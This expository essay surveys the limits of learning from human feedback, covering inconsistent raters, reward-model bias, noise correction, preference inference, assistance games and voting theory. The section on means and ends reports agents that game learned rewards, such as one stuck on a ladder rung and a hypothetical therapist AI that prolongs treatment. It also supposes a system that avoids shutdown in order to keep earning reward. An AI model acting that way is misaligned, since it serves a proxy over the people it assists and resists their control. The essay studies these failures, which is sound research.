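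They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. People in the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half. Age, education, politics and the other traits they examined did not predict who would be inconsistent, so developers could not use those traits to screen for inconsistent raters in advance.

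The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people and counting a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the less consistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. An appendix instead reports that 17 requests changed, which would be 11.3% if the simulation used all 150. Another 11 changed when the panels came only from the less consistent half, and the two counts together would make 18.7%. The size of the filtering effect is therefore somewhat uncertain.

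The filter may also remove the wrong people. The ratio compares ratings of different requests on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same request. Suppose one person gives 95 to every request about children and 5 to every request about companies. Her ratio is 0, so she counts as perfectly consistent. Someone who judges each request on its details could get a ratio near 1, because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests with different levels of harm. The filter would remove this second person, who may be the more careful evaluator.

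This could also explain why the more "consistent" people gave higher harm ratings. They may have reacted to alarming topics, while others noticed that some requests on those topics were fairly innocent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### When an unstable preference is good enough

Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts still gives developers useful information. Her choices don't have to be consistent, because the Bradley–Terry formula can represent her leaning towards A as a moderate reward gap.

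Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences. If she picks A when she is thinking about accuracy and B when she is thinking about warmth, her 75% reflects things she cares about, and training on it can be reasonable. But the same figure has a worse cause if she always picks the answer on the left and A is there three times in four. Randomising the order would reduce the figure to 50% and the reward gap to zero, so here developers can fix the problem by changing the question rather than the statistics.

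Another reply is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each evaluator a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that developers should treat different kinds of inconsistency differently, by discarding or discounting non-attitudes, rewording questions that produce unstable answers, and keeping real disagreements. This is sensible in principle, but developers would have to tell these cases apart, and the 44 examples show how hard that can be.

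Repeating some questions would at least help. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing evaluators 5 to 8% of the items again, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. They also suggest letting evaluators answer "unsure", and testing different wordings where the stakes are higher.

Even perfectly consistent answers would not prove that developers had measured what they intended. Two evaluators may each apply the word "helpful" consistently, though one takes it to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Developers cannot discover this misunderstanding by repeating their questions, so they would need to interview evaluators or compare how different groups use the word.

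### Length, confidence and polish

The long, confident answer about rice illustrates the common worry that an answer's length can sway evaluators. Kirk and colleagues told every model in PRISM to keep its answers to 50 words, partly so that length would not distort people's preferences. The limit makes the comparisons fairer, but it also means that PRISM cannot show how much length would have swayed people.

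A reward model trained on human choices can provide indirect evidence. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied an open reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic. In each pair, people had picked the more helpful or less harmful conversation. GPT-4 labelled each text for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score.

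After the training, other things being equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that was not eloquent. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made the model disagree more with people's choices. So style did affect the scores. But the bonus for eloquence had been 1.40 before the training, so this set of human choices seems to have reduced it. We can't simply assume that a reward model learned its biases from the people who trained it.

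In 26% of pairs, the trained model also gave the higher score to the conversation people had rejected. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to noisy human labels. GPT-4 matched the human choice 86% of the time on pairs where the reward model had agreed with people both before and after training, but only 34% of the time on pairs where it had disagreed throughout. People may have made mistakes that both AI models avoided, or the two models may share a bias, which is possible even for models trained independently.

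These biases are a bigger problem once a system trains on the scores, because it may learn to produce whatever evaluators overrate.

### What noise correction can recover

Several methods from 2026 try to repair human feedback before or during training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each evaluator is. The method estimates the right answer to each comparison from the votes, checks how often each evaluator matches these answers, and then estimates the answers again with more weight on the more reliable evaluators. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

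The method then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable evaluators agree. If five equally reliable evaluators split three to two, their agreement score is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a unanimous vote scores 1. The training weights calculated from these scores never fall below one half, so comparisons with split votes still count. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

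They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", although they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. The method works well if evaluators make independent mistakes. But if three out of five people always mistake the longer answer for the better one, it will tend to rate the other two as unreliable. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that methods based on consensus fail in this way when most evaluators share a bias.

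Their solution is to test evaluators against a few independently verifiable facts, such as a physical constant or a strict safety rule. After each test, an evaluator loses weight, and larger errors lose her more. Suppose five evaluators start with equal weight and four of them reward flattery, so those four hold 80% of the influence. Suppose also that each of the four is off by 0.5 on every test, the honest evaluator makes no errors, and the learning rate is 1. Each test then multiplies the weight of each of the four, relative to the honest evaluator's, by e^(−0.5). After ten tests, the four together hold 2.6% of the influence.

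This works if honesty on the tests predicts honesty elsewhere. An evaluator might rate answers about physical constants honestly and still give top ratings to anyone who praises her poetry. It is also hard to say what the independent facts would be for questions of taste or values.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels instead. They allow the error rate to vary from one answer to another, since people rarely miss an ignored instruction but often differ about tone. If μ is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and ν is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one, then

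$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

With both error rates at 20%, the formula turns the 74% for the rice answer back into 90%. If the error rates are known, it can also correct systematic error, which collecting more votes cannot do. When half of A's supporters switched to B and nobody switched the other way, μ was 0.5 and ν was 0, so the formula gives 0.45/0.5, or 90%. The correction fails when the two rates add up to 1, because people are then equally likely to approve of good and bad answers.

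Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and deliberately flipping some of the others. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. R² rose on all three datasets, from −0.187 to 0.343, from 0.383 to 0.483 and from 0.652 to 0.803. Training a language model with a corrected reward model also raised its score on one safety benchmark from 0.665 to 0.794.

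These are real improvements, but the "clean" labels were the datasets' original labels before the researchers added noise. If the original evaluators shared a bias, even a perfect correction would restore it. The tests show that the method can undo simulated errors, but not how well it would handle the mistakes people actually make.

An example from Pan and colleagues shows that a clean label can hide a judgment about which quality matters more. One reply offers practical help and another offers reassurance. They say that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more, but then suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so choosing reassurance counts as noise. If a reply gave the wrong meeting time, an expert could supply the clean label by checking the request. Here, the expert would first have to decide whether practical help matters more than reassurance.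 A person whose preference depends on which of the two she is thinking about could not tell him.

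## Inferring what people value from flawed judgements

Anyone who corrects human feedback needs to know which judgements are mistakes. Suppose a man always prefers the longer of two answers. He may be mistaking length for quality each time, or he may like detail, and his choices would look the same in either case.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people choose optimally apart from random mistakes. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer their values and their mistakes at the same time.

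### One slice of cake, four explanations

Suppose a woman eats cake whenever someone offers it. The natural explanation is that she loves cake and chooses well, but she would behave the same way if she hated cake and always chose what she liked least. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that observation alone cannot tell such explanations apart.

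They divide the causes of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R contains what a person values, and a planner p turns those values into a policy π. All her skill, biases and lapses belong to the planner. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. For every planner p there is also a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. So if p and R fit her behaviour, their opposites do too:

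$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

Two stranger explanations also fit, and each would lead an assistant to treat her differently.

| What she values | How she chooses | How an assistant should help |
|---|---|---|
| She loves cake | She picks what she values most | Bring her cake |
| She hates cake | She picks what she values least | Keep cake away from her |
| She values nothing | She acts in a fixed way, whatever her values | It makes no difference |
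| She values doing exactly what she does | She picks what she values most | Help her do what she would have done anyway, mistakes included |

Watching her for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and any reward function still fits her behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Asking her would not help either, since speaking is also behaviour. If she always picked what she valued least, she could say that she loved cake while hating it, and give five stars to the answers she liked least.

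Physicists can also have two theories that make identical predictions, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that it then does not matter which one they use. But an assistant has to act on its explanation of the woman's behaviour, by either bringing her cake or keeping it away. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

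### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs to that program. The explanation that the woman hates cake and chooses badly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she loves cake and chooses well, however complicated she is.

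The last two explanations in the table are simpler still. Applying her planner to her reward function gives her policy, so any program that gives the planner and reward function also gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the policy. The explanation that she values nothing is hardly longer than that description, because it amounts to "she follows π". The explanation that she values what she does adds only a rule that gives her a reward of 1 for following π and 0 for anything else.

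A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour also has to state where it falls short of her values. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer needs only the prices to predict what people will pay, but to infer what they value, he also has to decide how much of each price was due to bias.

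Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this extra information makes the realistic explanation more complex than the strange ones. Part of their evidence is that people disagree about what is irrational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, people gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the opposing view. A list of someone's biases therefore also contains information about the person who wrote it.

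The result depends on which programming language is used to measure a program's length, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, which has no settled definition. They also find that the problem remains under measures that count a program's running time. Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Armstrong on the same result, notes that the proof does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

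### Assumptions about error, and where they come from

Nobody who meets the woman will seriously believe that she hates cake. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes this point with an example from his own morning, when he picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, although he could have stabbed himself. The perverse explanation is that he wanted to be stabbed. He thinks this one example is enough to reject that explanation, and that a modest assumption, such as that people pursue their goals better than chance, would rule out most of the absurd reward functions.

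Armstrong accepts that any particular explanation is easy to reject, but he replies that too many others remain, and that nobody has specified the natural assumptions in enough detail for the inference to work. Even the assumption that people do "better than chance" could mislead. Another participant in the discussion asks what would follow if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making the future worse than random actions would. An AI system that assumed people were competent would then conclude that they wanted a bad future.

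RLHF already relies on an assumption of this kind. The Bradley–Terry formula treats evaluators as noisily rational, meaning they tend to pick the better answer and err only at random. This assumption rules out the perverse cake-eater, but it also leads RLHF to treat systematic errors, such as mistaking length for quality, as values.

Some researchers have tried to model particular errors, such as short-sighted planning, and to infer a person's biases and preferences together. Others start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the behaviour of someone who errs systematically, an approach Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first attempt. These methods assume less than the Bradley–Terry formula, but they still require some assumptions about what mistakes look like.

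Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Calling a choice a mistake means that the person ought to have chosen differently by her own standards, and a record of her choices does not show what she ought to have chosen. People clearly share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. This agreement is a good reason for optimism about cases like the knives and sandwiches, but it helps less with the Allais paradox, or with a patient whose decision depends on how the doctor words the question.

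Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to discuss whether we could avoid the assumptions by looking inside the brain. Alice has a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the probabilities favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and expect to lose because he is so confident. She is rational in both cases, but her goals in this hand are opposite.

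If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it had consulted the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would need to be sure that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represented that probability, and brains don't have labelled variables. We could also watch how Alice plays when she can see Bob's cards. That would satisfy most people, but interpreting her play would rely on the same everyday assumptions about human motives that an AI system lacks.

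The commenter who told the sandwich story also doubts that there is a true answer. If a person is not made up of a planner and a reward function, no way of dividing her behaviour into the two is the true one, though some are more useful than others. Human reward could still be a usable target, because an AI system could act on conclusions that hold under every reasonable assumption about error, just as it could act when every reasonable weighting of someone's values favours the same option. However, "what the evaluator really wants" would depend partly on who decided which assumptions were reasonable.

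### When a choice is about the future

An observer can misread what someone values even when that person makes no mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should serve more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

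The difference between these motives is the difference between reward, which is how good a situation is in itself, and value, which also counts the rewards to come. People often choose by value, so a reward model that treats their choices as reports of reward will give high scores to things they want only as a means to something else.

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do in a world with three states: a common state, a means and an end. We might think of these as ordinary life, the dentist's chair and the relief of a cured toothache. In the common state, the system gets a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it has probability ε at each step of reaching the means, where each step gives a reward of −1. From the means it can move to the end, which gives a reward of M, and then it returns to the common state. It can stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely, but not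 at the end.

Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A system that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 over those 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. This is the best possible result, and in general it is

$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that a proxy gets every reward right except at the means, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full cycle earns 5 + 100 = 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, but staying at the means earns 5 a step. The system therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst any policy can produce. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the means has the same effect.

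### Three theorems about means and ends

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem concerns proxies that mix reward and value. If r is the true reward and V is the value of each state under the best policy, then a proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

for some positive number c and some number k, which only change the scale and the zero point. They prove that even a tiny degree of conflation is disastrous in this world when M is large enough and ε small enough, because a system that maximises the proxy then earns −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β slightly above 0.02 is sufficient. The proxy that gave 5 to the means has a β of about 0.06.

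The second theorem gives conditions under which ordinary reward learning produces such a proxy. Suppose evaluators compare pairs of single steps that begin in the same state and judge each step by where it leads, but the standard method assumes they judge it by reward alone. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In the example, the means would get 97.06 more than the common state and the end 99.03 more. The means scores almost as highly as the end because the end is only one step away.

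According to the third theorem, a system that maximises this learned reward in the three-state world stays at the means and earns −1. The result holds for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = 0.01, this requires only that M be greater than about 1.01, so the end does not have to be especially valuable.

The evaluators in this example have made no mistake, because being at the means really is almost as good as being at the end, provided one then moves on. If the system used their scores only to choose its next step, it would go from a score of 97.06 to one of 99.03, as they wanted. The error comes from adding up the scores over time, which lets the system collect the expected benefit of the end at every step without ever reaching it.

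For this reason, a chatbot trained with standard RLHF, where each separate answer gets one score, is less exposed to the problem. If an evaluator prefers candid advice about a cover letter because she expects it to lead to a job, the chatbot should learn from that expectation. The danger is greater for systems that act over many steps and receive a score at each one.

Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from 2018, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained systems to play video games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

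Their other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from professional transcripts that it is good when a patient resists for one minute the urge to wash his hands. A human therapist would gradually lengthen the time until the patient recovered. The AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever, since a cured patient stops coming. They also imagine people who want a system to shut down and reward it for steps towards doing so. The system might then stay on to keep taking those steps.

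It is hard to say how common the problem is outside games. The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect that their definition of conflation is too strict for real settings. The second theorem's exact result also depends on comparing single steps. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value, though the first theorem suggests that a mixture can still cause the problem. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unpleasant but promising state is easy to stay in.

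### Judging an action against its alternatives

Evaluators may also be answering a different question, whether the system did as well as it could. For example, an evaluator might give a surgeon top marks for amputating a gangrenous leg to save the patient's life, because the alternatives were worse. A system that treats those marks as reward would have an incentive to let gangrene develop. Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people often give feedback this way, judging an action by comparing it with the best one. According to Marklund and colleagues, they also showed that a system that treats such feedback as immediate reward can learn to remain in unrewarding states.

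The technical term for this quantity is advantage. If Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally, and V is the value of behaving optimally from the start, then

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Regret is the advantage with its sign flipped. In the three-state world, moving on from the means has an advantage of 0, while staying there has an advantage of −1.97, because the system gets a reward of −1 and misses the 0.97 it could have averaged.

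*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer mistakes advantage for reward. Marklund and colleagues report that the mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact, since the best policies stay the same. A system in the three-state world would get −1.97 for every step it stayed at the means, so it would move on. Feedback about regret is therefore safer than feedback about value, even when a developer misinterprets both.

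A learned model gives only approximate advantages, and Knox and colleagues found that systems trained on these did poorly in a set of tasks that end. A small error could cause this. The best action at each step should score exactly 0. If the model scores it at 0.1, a system that takes 1,000 steps earns 100, so it has an incentive never to finish. If the model scores it at −0.1, the system has an incentive to finish as soon as possible, even badly.

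An evaluator who gives a thumbs-up could thus be reporting reward, value or advantage, and may not know which. Developers could tell evaluators which one to judge, but the three are not easy to keep apart. For example, someone who watches a robot walk towards a door is likely to think about where it is going.

### What evaluators believe about the system

Feedback about regret also depends on what the evaluator thinks was possible. Suppose two people watch a delivery robot take ten minutes to go round a building. One believes it could have climbed the stairs and arrived in five, so she marks it down. The other knows it cannot climb stairs and gives it full marks. They want the same thing from the robot, but a reward model trained on their ratings would record a disagreement about values.

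Evaluators can be wrong about what a system did as well as what it could do. In a 2017 simulation, people watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, so they approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such approval as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. If developers know that she thought the hand was grasping the ball, they can conclude that she likes grasping and reward actual grasping.

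Lang and Forré assume that she judges behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Let R_i be how much she likes feature i, λ_i how strongly the feature is really present, and e_i how strongly she believes it to be present. The score she gives and the score she would give if she knew everything are then

$$G_{\text{given}} = \sum_i e_i R_i \qquad\qquad G_{\text{true}} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

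A developer who knows her beliefs can use the scores she gives to work out R, and then calculate the true scores.

In one of their examples, an evaluator misses a security hole in some code. Suppose, with scores added for illustration, that she gives 3 to a valid program because she doesn't notice its hole, and −5 to another valid program whose hole she does notice. She believed the first program was secure, so her score of 3 is the weight she gives validity, and she must give a hole a weight of −8. The method can therefore correct the first program's score to 3 − 8 = −5 by her own standards, without asking her to look at it again.

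It needs at least one case in which she noticed a hole. If she had missed every hole, her scores would be consistent with any weight for holes, even a positive one, and a system could be rewarded for insecure code. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the true scores can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In one example, a child's scores for four stories are enough to work out that she likes scary and non-linear stories and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking.

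A mistaken model of her beliefs can be worse than no correction. If the developer wrongly assumes that she saw the hole in the first program, and she also gives 3 to a program with no hole, he will infer that she does not care about holes. An ordinary reward model makes the same mistake by default if it can detect a fault that its evaluators cannot, and training a system on it would not discourage such faults.

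But the developer has to know that the program contains a hole and that the evaluator overlooked it. If he could always tell, he would hardly need her score. Lang and Forré therefore consider a looser requirement. The developer could use a broader model that can represent whatever the evaluator's true beliefs and values imply, even if he doesn't know exactly what those beliefs and values are. A broader model usually leaves more possibilities open, but if her scores still rule out all but one, the inference is correct.

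They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, because other researchers have found that simple linear maps can extract interpretable features from these representations. The proposal is preliminary and their paper is theoretical. The model they propose would also have to capture evaluators' false beliefs, which is harder than capturing what is true. For example, an AI model that can detect the hole may be unable to predict whether a tired programmer would have seen it.

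### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the developer infers a reward function and then trains a system to maximise it. In an assistance game, the system never treats the reward function as settled. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed this approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and an AI system both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with a range of possible reward functions, treats whatever the person does as evidence about which is right, and accounts for its remaining uncertainty when it acts.

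Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to order a birthday cake for the woman. It believes there is a 60% chance she loves cake, which would make the cake worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance she hates it, which would make it worth −10. If it orders without asking, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it orders only if she loves cake, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking has the higher expected benefit, so the assistant would ask her without being specifically programmed to.

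This improves on maximising a fixed proxy, which gives a system no reason to ask questions after training. But the assistant still needs a planner to know how her answers relate to her values. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to tell the truth and to say the opposite of what she wants. A "yes" is then just as likely whether she loves cake or hates it, so the probability that she loves it stays at 60%. Uncertainty about the reward does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the assistant learns nothing from her answers without an assumption about how she errs.

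The assumption also determines how much the assistant listens to her. If she answers wrongly with probability q, asking is worth 6 − 10q, so ordering without asking is better when q is above 0.4. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that best serves an irrational person's preferences should not blindly obey her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by the same reasoning, such a robot would take control away from her. Suppose the woman makes mistakes only 5% of the time, but the assistant believes the rate is 45%. It will order without asking and get 2, when asking would have been worth 5.5.

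An assistant can also trust her too much. Suppose she says yes to everyone who offers her cake, because she is polite. The assistant assumes that she answers correctly 90% of the time and that her mistakes are independent, so each "yes" multiplies the odds that she loves cake by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds start at 1.5 to 1. After five yeses, they are 1.5 × 9⁵, or about 88,600 to 1, although her answers contained no information about whether she loves cake. If she then overcomes her politeness and says no, the odds fall only to about 9,800 to 1, so the assistant will treat her refusal as a mistake and order the cake.

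A defender of assistance games can reply that this assistant had a poor model of people, and that a better one would allow for politeness. Allowing for politeness does help. If the assistant had assigned a 10% probability to her saying yes whatever she felt, it would still put the chance that she hated cake at almost 10% after five acceptances. It would then have a reason to check whether she leaves the cake on her plate.

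But someone had to think of politeness beforehand, and people say things they do not mean for many other reasons. The designer could allow for all of them by making the assistant very uncertain about how people err. But the more kinds of error the assistant considers possible, the less it learns from anything she says. If it ruled out no kind of error, it could not tell whether she had enjoyed the cake even if she finished it.

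## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Even if developers could work out exactly what each person valued, they would still have to decide what a system should do when people want different things. RLHF usually settles this without anyone deciding it, because developers put all the evaluators' comparisons into one dataset and the reward model learns a single score for each answer.

### Pooled comparisons as votes

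Suppose a student asks an AI assistant whether voting should be compulsory. Answer A argues for one side, answer B sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer C declines to discuss politics. Of 100 evaluators, 60 want an opinion and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 think a chatbot should not take sides and rank them B, C, A. The reward model receives the question and the answers, but not the kind of evaluator who made each comparison.

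*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such unrecorded influences on feedback "hidden context". It proves that when hidden context is present, standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up the points each answer gets from all evaluators. With three answers, each evaluator gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last.

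| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gives an opinion) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B (presents both sides) | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C (declines) | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 evaluators prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all three pairs gives B a reward 0.31 above A's, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, full training with β = 0.1 would make B about 21 times as common as A.

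If we remove C, A beats B by 60 votes to 40. Nobody has changed her mind about A or B, and C was nobody's first choice.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that relaxes the last assumption. An answer's score then depends on how often people prefer it to one drawn at random from those the developers sampled. In the example, B wins if refusals make up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A wins if they make up less. That share depends on the language model that wrote the answers, not on the evaluators. If the model tends to word its refusals in many slightly different ways, each version counts as a separate answer.

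Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as near-copies.

Developers can also change the winner when they prepare the data. Many reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues equate this with a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In this example, A beats both B and C, so A wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF also follows the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the one evaluator who compares A with B has a 40% chance of belonging to the minority.

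Neither winner is obviously a mistake. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and its critics say this rewards bland answers. A developer might reasonably choose Borda count for a chatbot that serves everyone, but RLHF applies it whether or not anyone chose it.

It also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 who want an opinion pretend to rank B last, A still gets 120 points but B falls to 80 and C rises to 100, so A wins. Paid contractors may not care enough to do this, but a political campaign rating a public chatbot might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses random dictatorship, a rule without this weakness, which follows the ranking of one person picked at random. Here it would choose A 60% of the time and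 B 40% of the time.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting gives a clear winner in this example, but it can fail in others, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no answer beats both of the others.

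A reward model has to score the three answers on one scale, and here the best fit gives them equal scores. Training then leaves their relative odds unchanged, so the student is most likely to get whichever of the three the starting model was already most likely to give.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule escapes every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and asked them to meet four conditions:

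- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings, and the group's ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because it can produce cycles. A reward model that can give any score to any answer fails the third, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is why removing C changed the order of A and B.

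Groups may still have preferences worth serving despite Arrow's theorem. When everyone agrees, every sensible rule gives the same answer. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. If developers knew how much each person stood to gain and could compare those gains between people, they could add up the gains and avoid the problem.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons do not directly record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and each loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 50. Including the information would raise the average benefit by 0.2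 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units per person, yet the assistant learns to leave it out.

They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit. They do not conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more, since a system that catered to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit this lack of information can cost. They suppose that each person values each answer at some utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number η. A higher η means that people more reliably pick the answer they value more. The distortion of a training method is

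$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the trained policy}}$$

For example, suppose η is 5. Thirty per cent of users value answer Y at 1 and X at 0, while the other 70% value X at 0.2 and Y at 0. The first group picks Y 99.3% of the time. The second group cares less and picks X only 73.1% of the time. X still wins with 51.4% of the votes, though its average utility is 0.14 and Y's is 0.30. For this population, the ratio is about 2.1.

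Inconsistency helped here because people waver more when they care less. If everyone had always picked the answer they valued more, X would have won by 70% to 30%. The closer result partly reflects how strongly people feel.

The table gives Gölz and colleagues' bounds for unlimited data and large η. The last column applies when developers also limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

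| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

At η = 5, the exact minimum for any method is 2.53, so with any method, some population would get less than 40% of the achievable average benefit. But these are worst cases and do not measure how much users of a real chatbot lose.

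Asking each person more questions can help. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart. How long someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

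### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real models use one set of parameters for all answers, so changing the score of one answer also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. They found cases in which every evaluator prefers one answer to another, but the best-fitting model gives the preferred answer a lower score.

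This happens because training finds the weights that best fit the comparisons as a whole. If most comparisons depend on, say, how detailed the answers are, those weights may fit them well but misrank a pair of answers on which everyone agrees. Counting votes would never do this, so the error here comes from the model rather than the voting rule.

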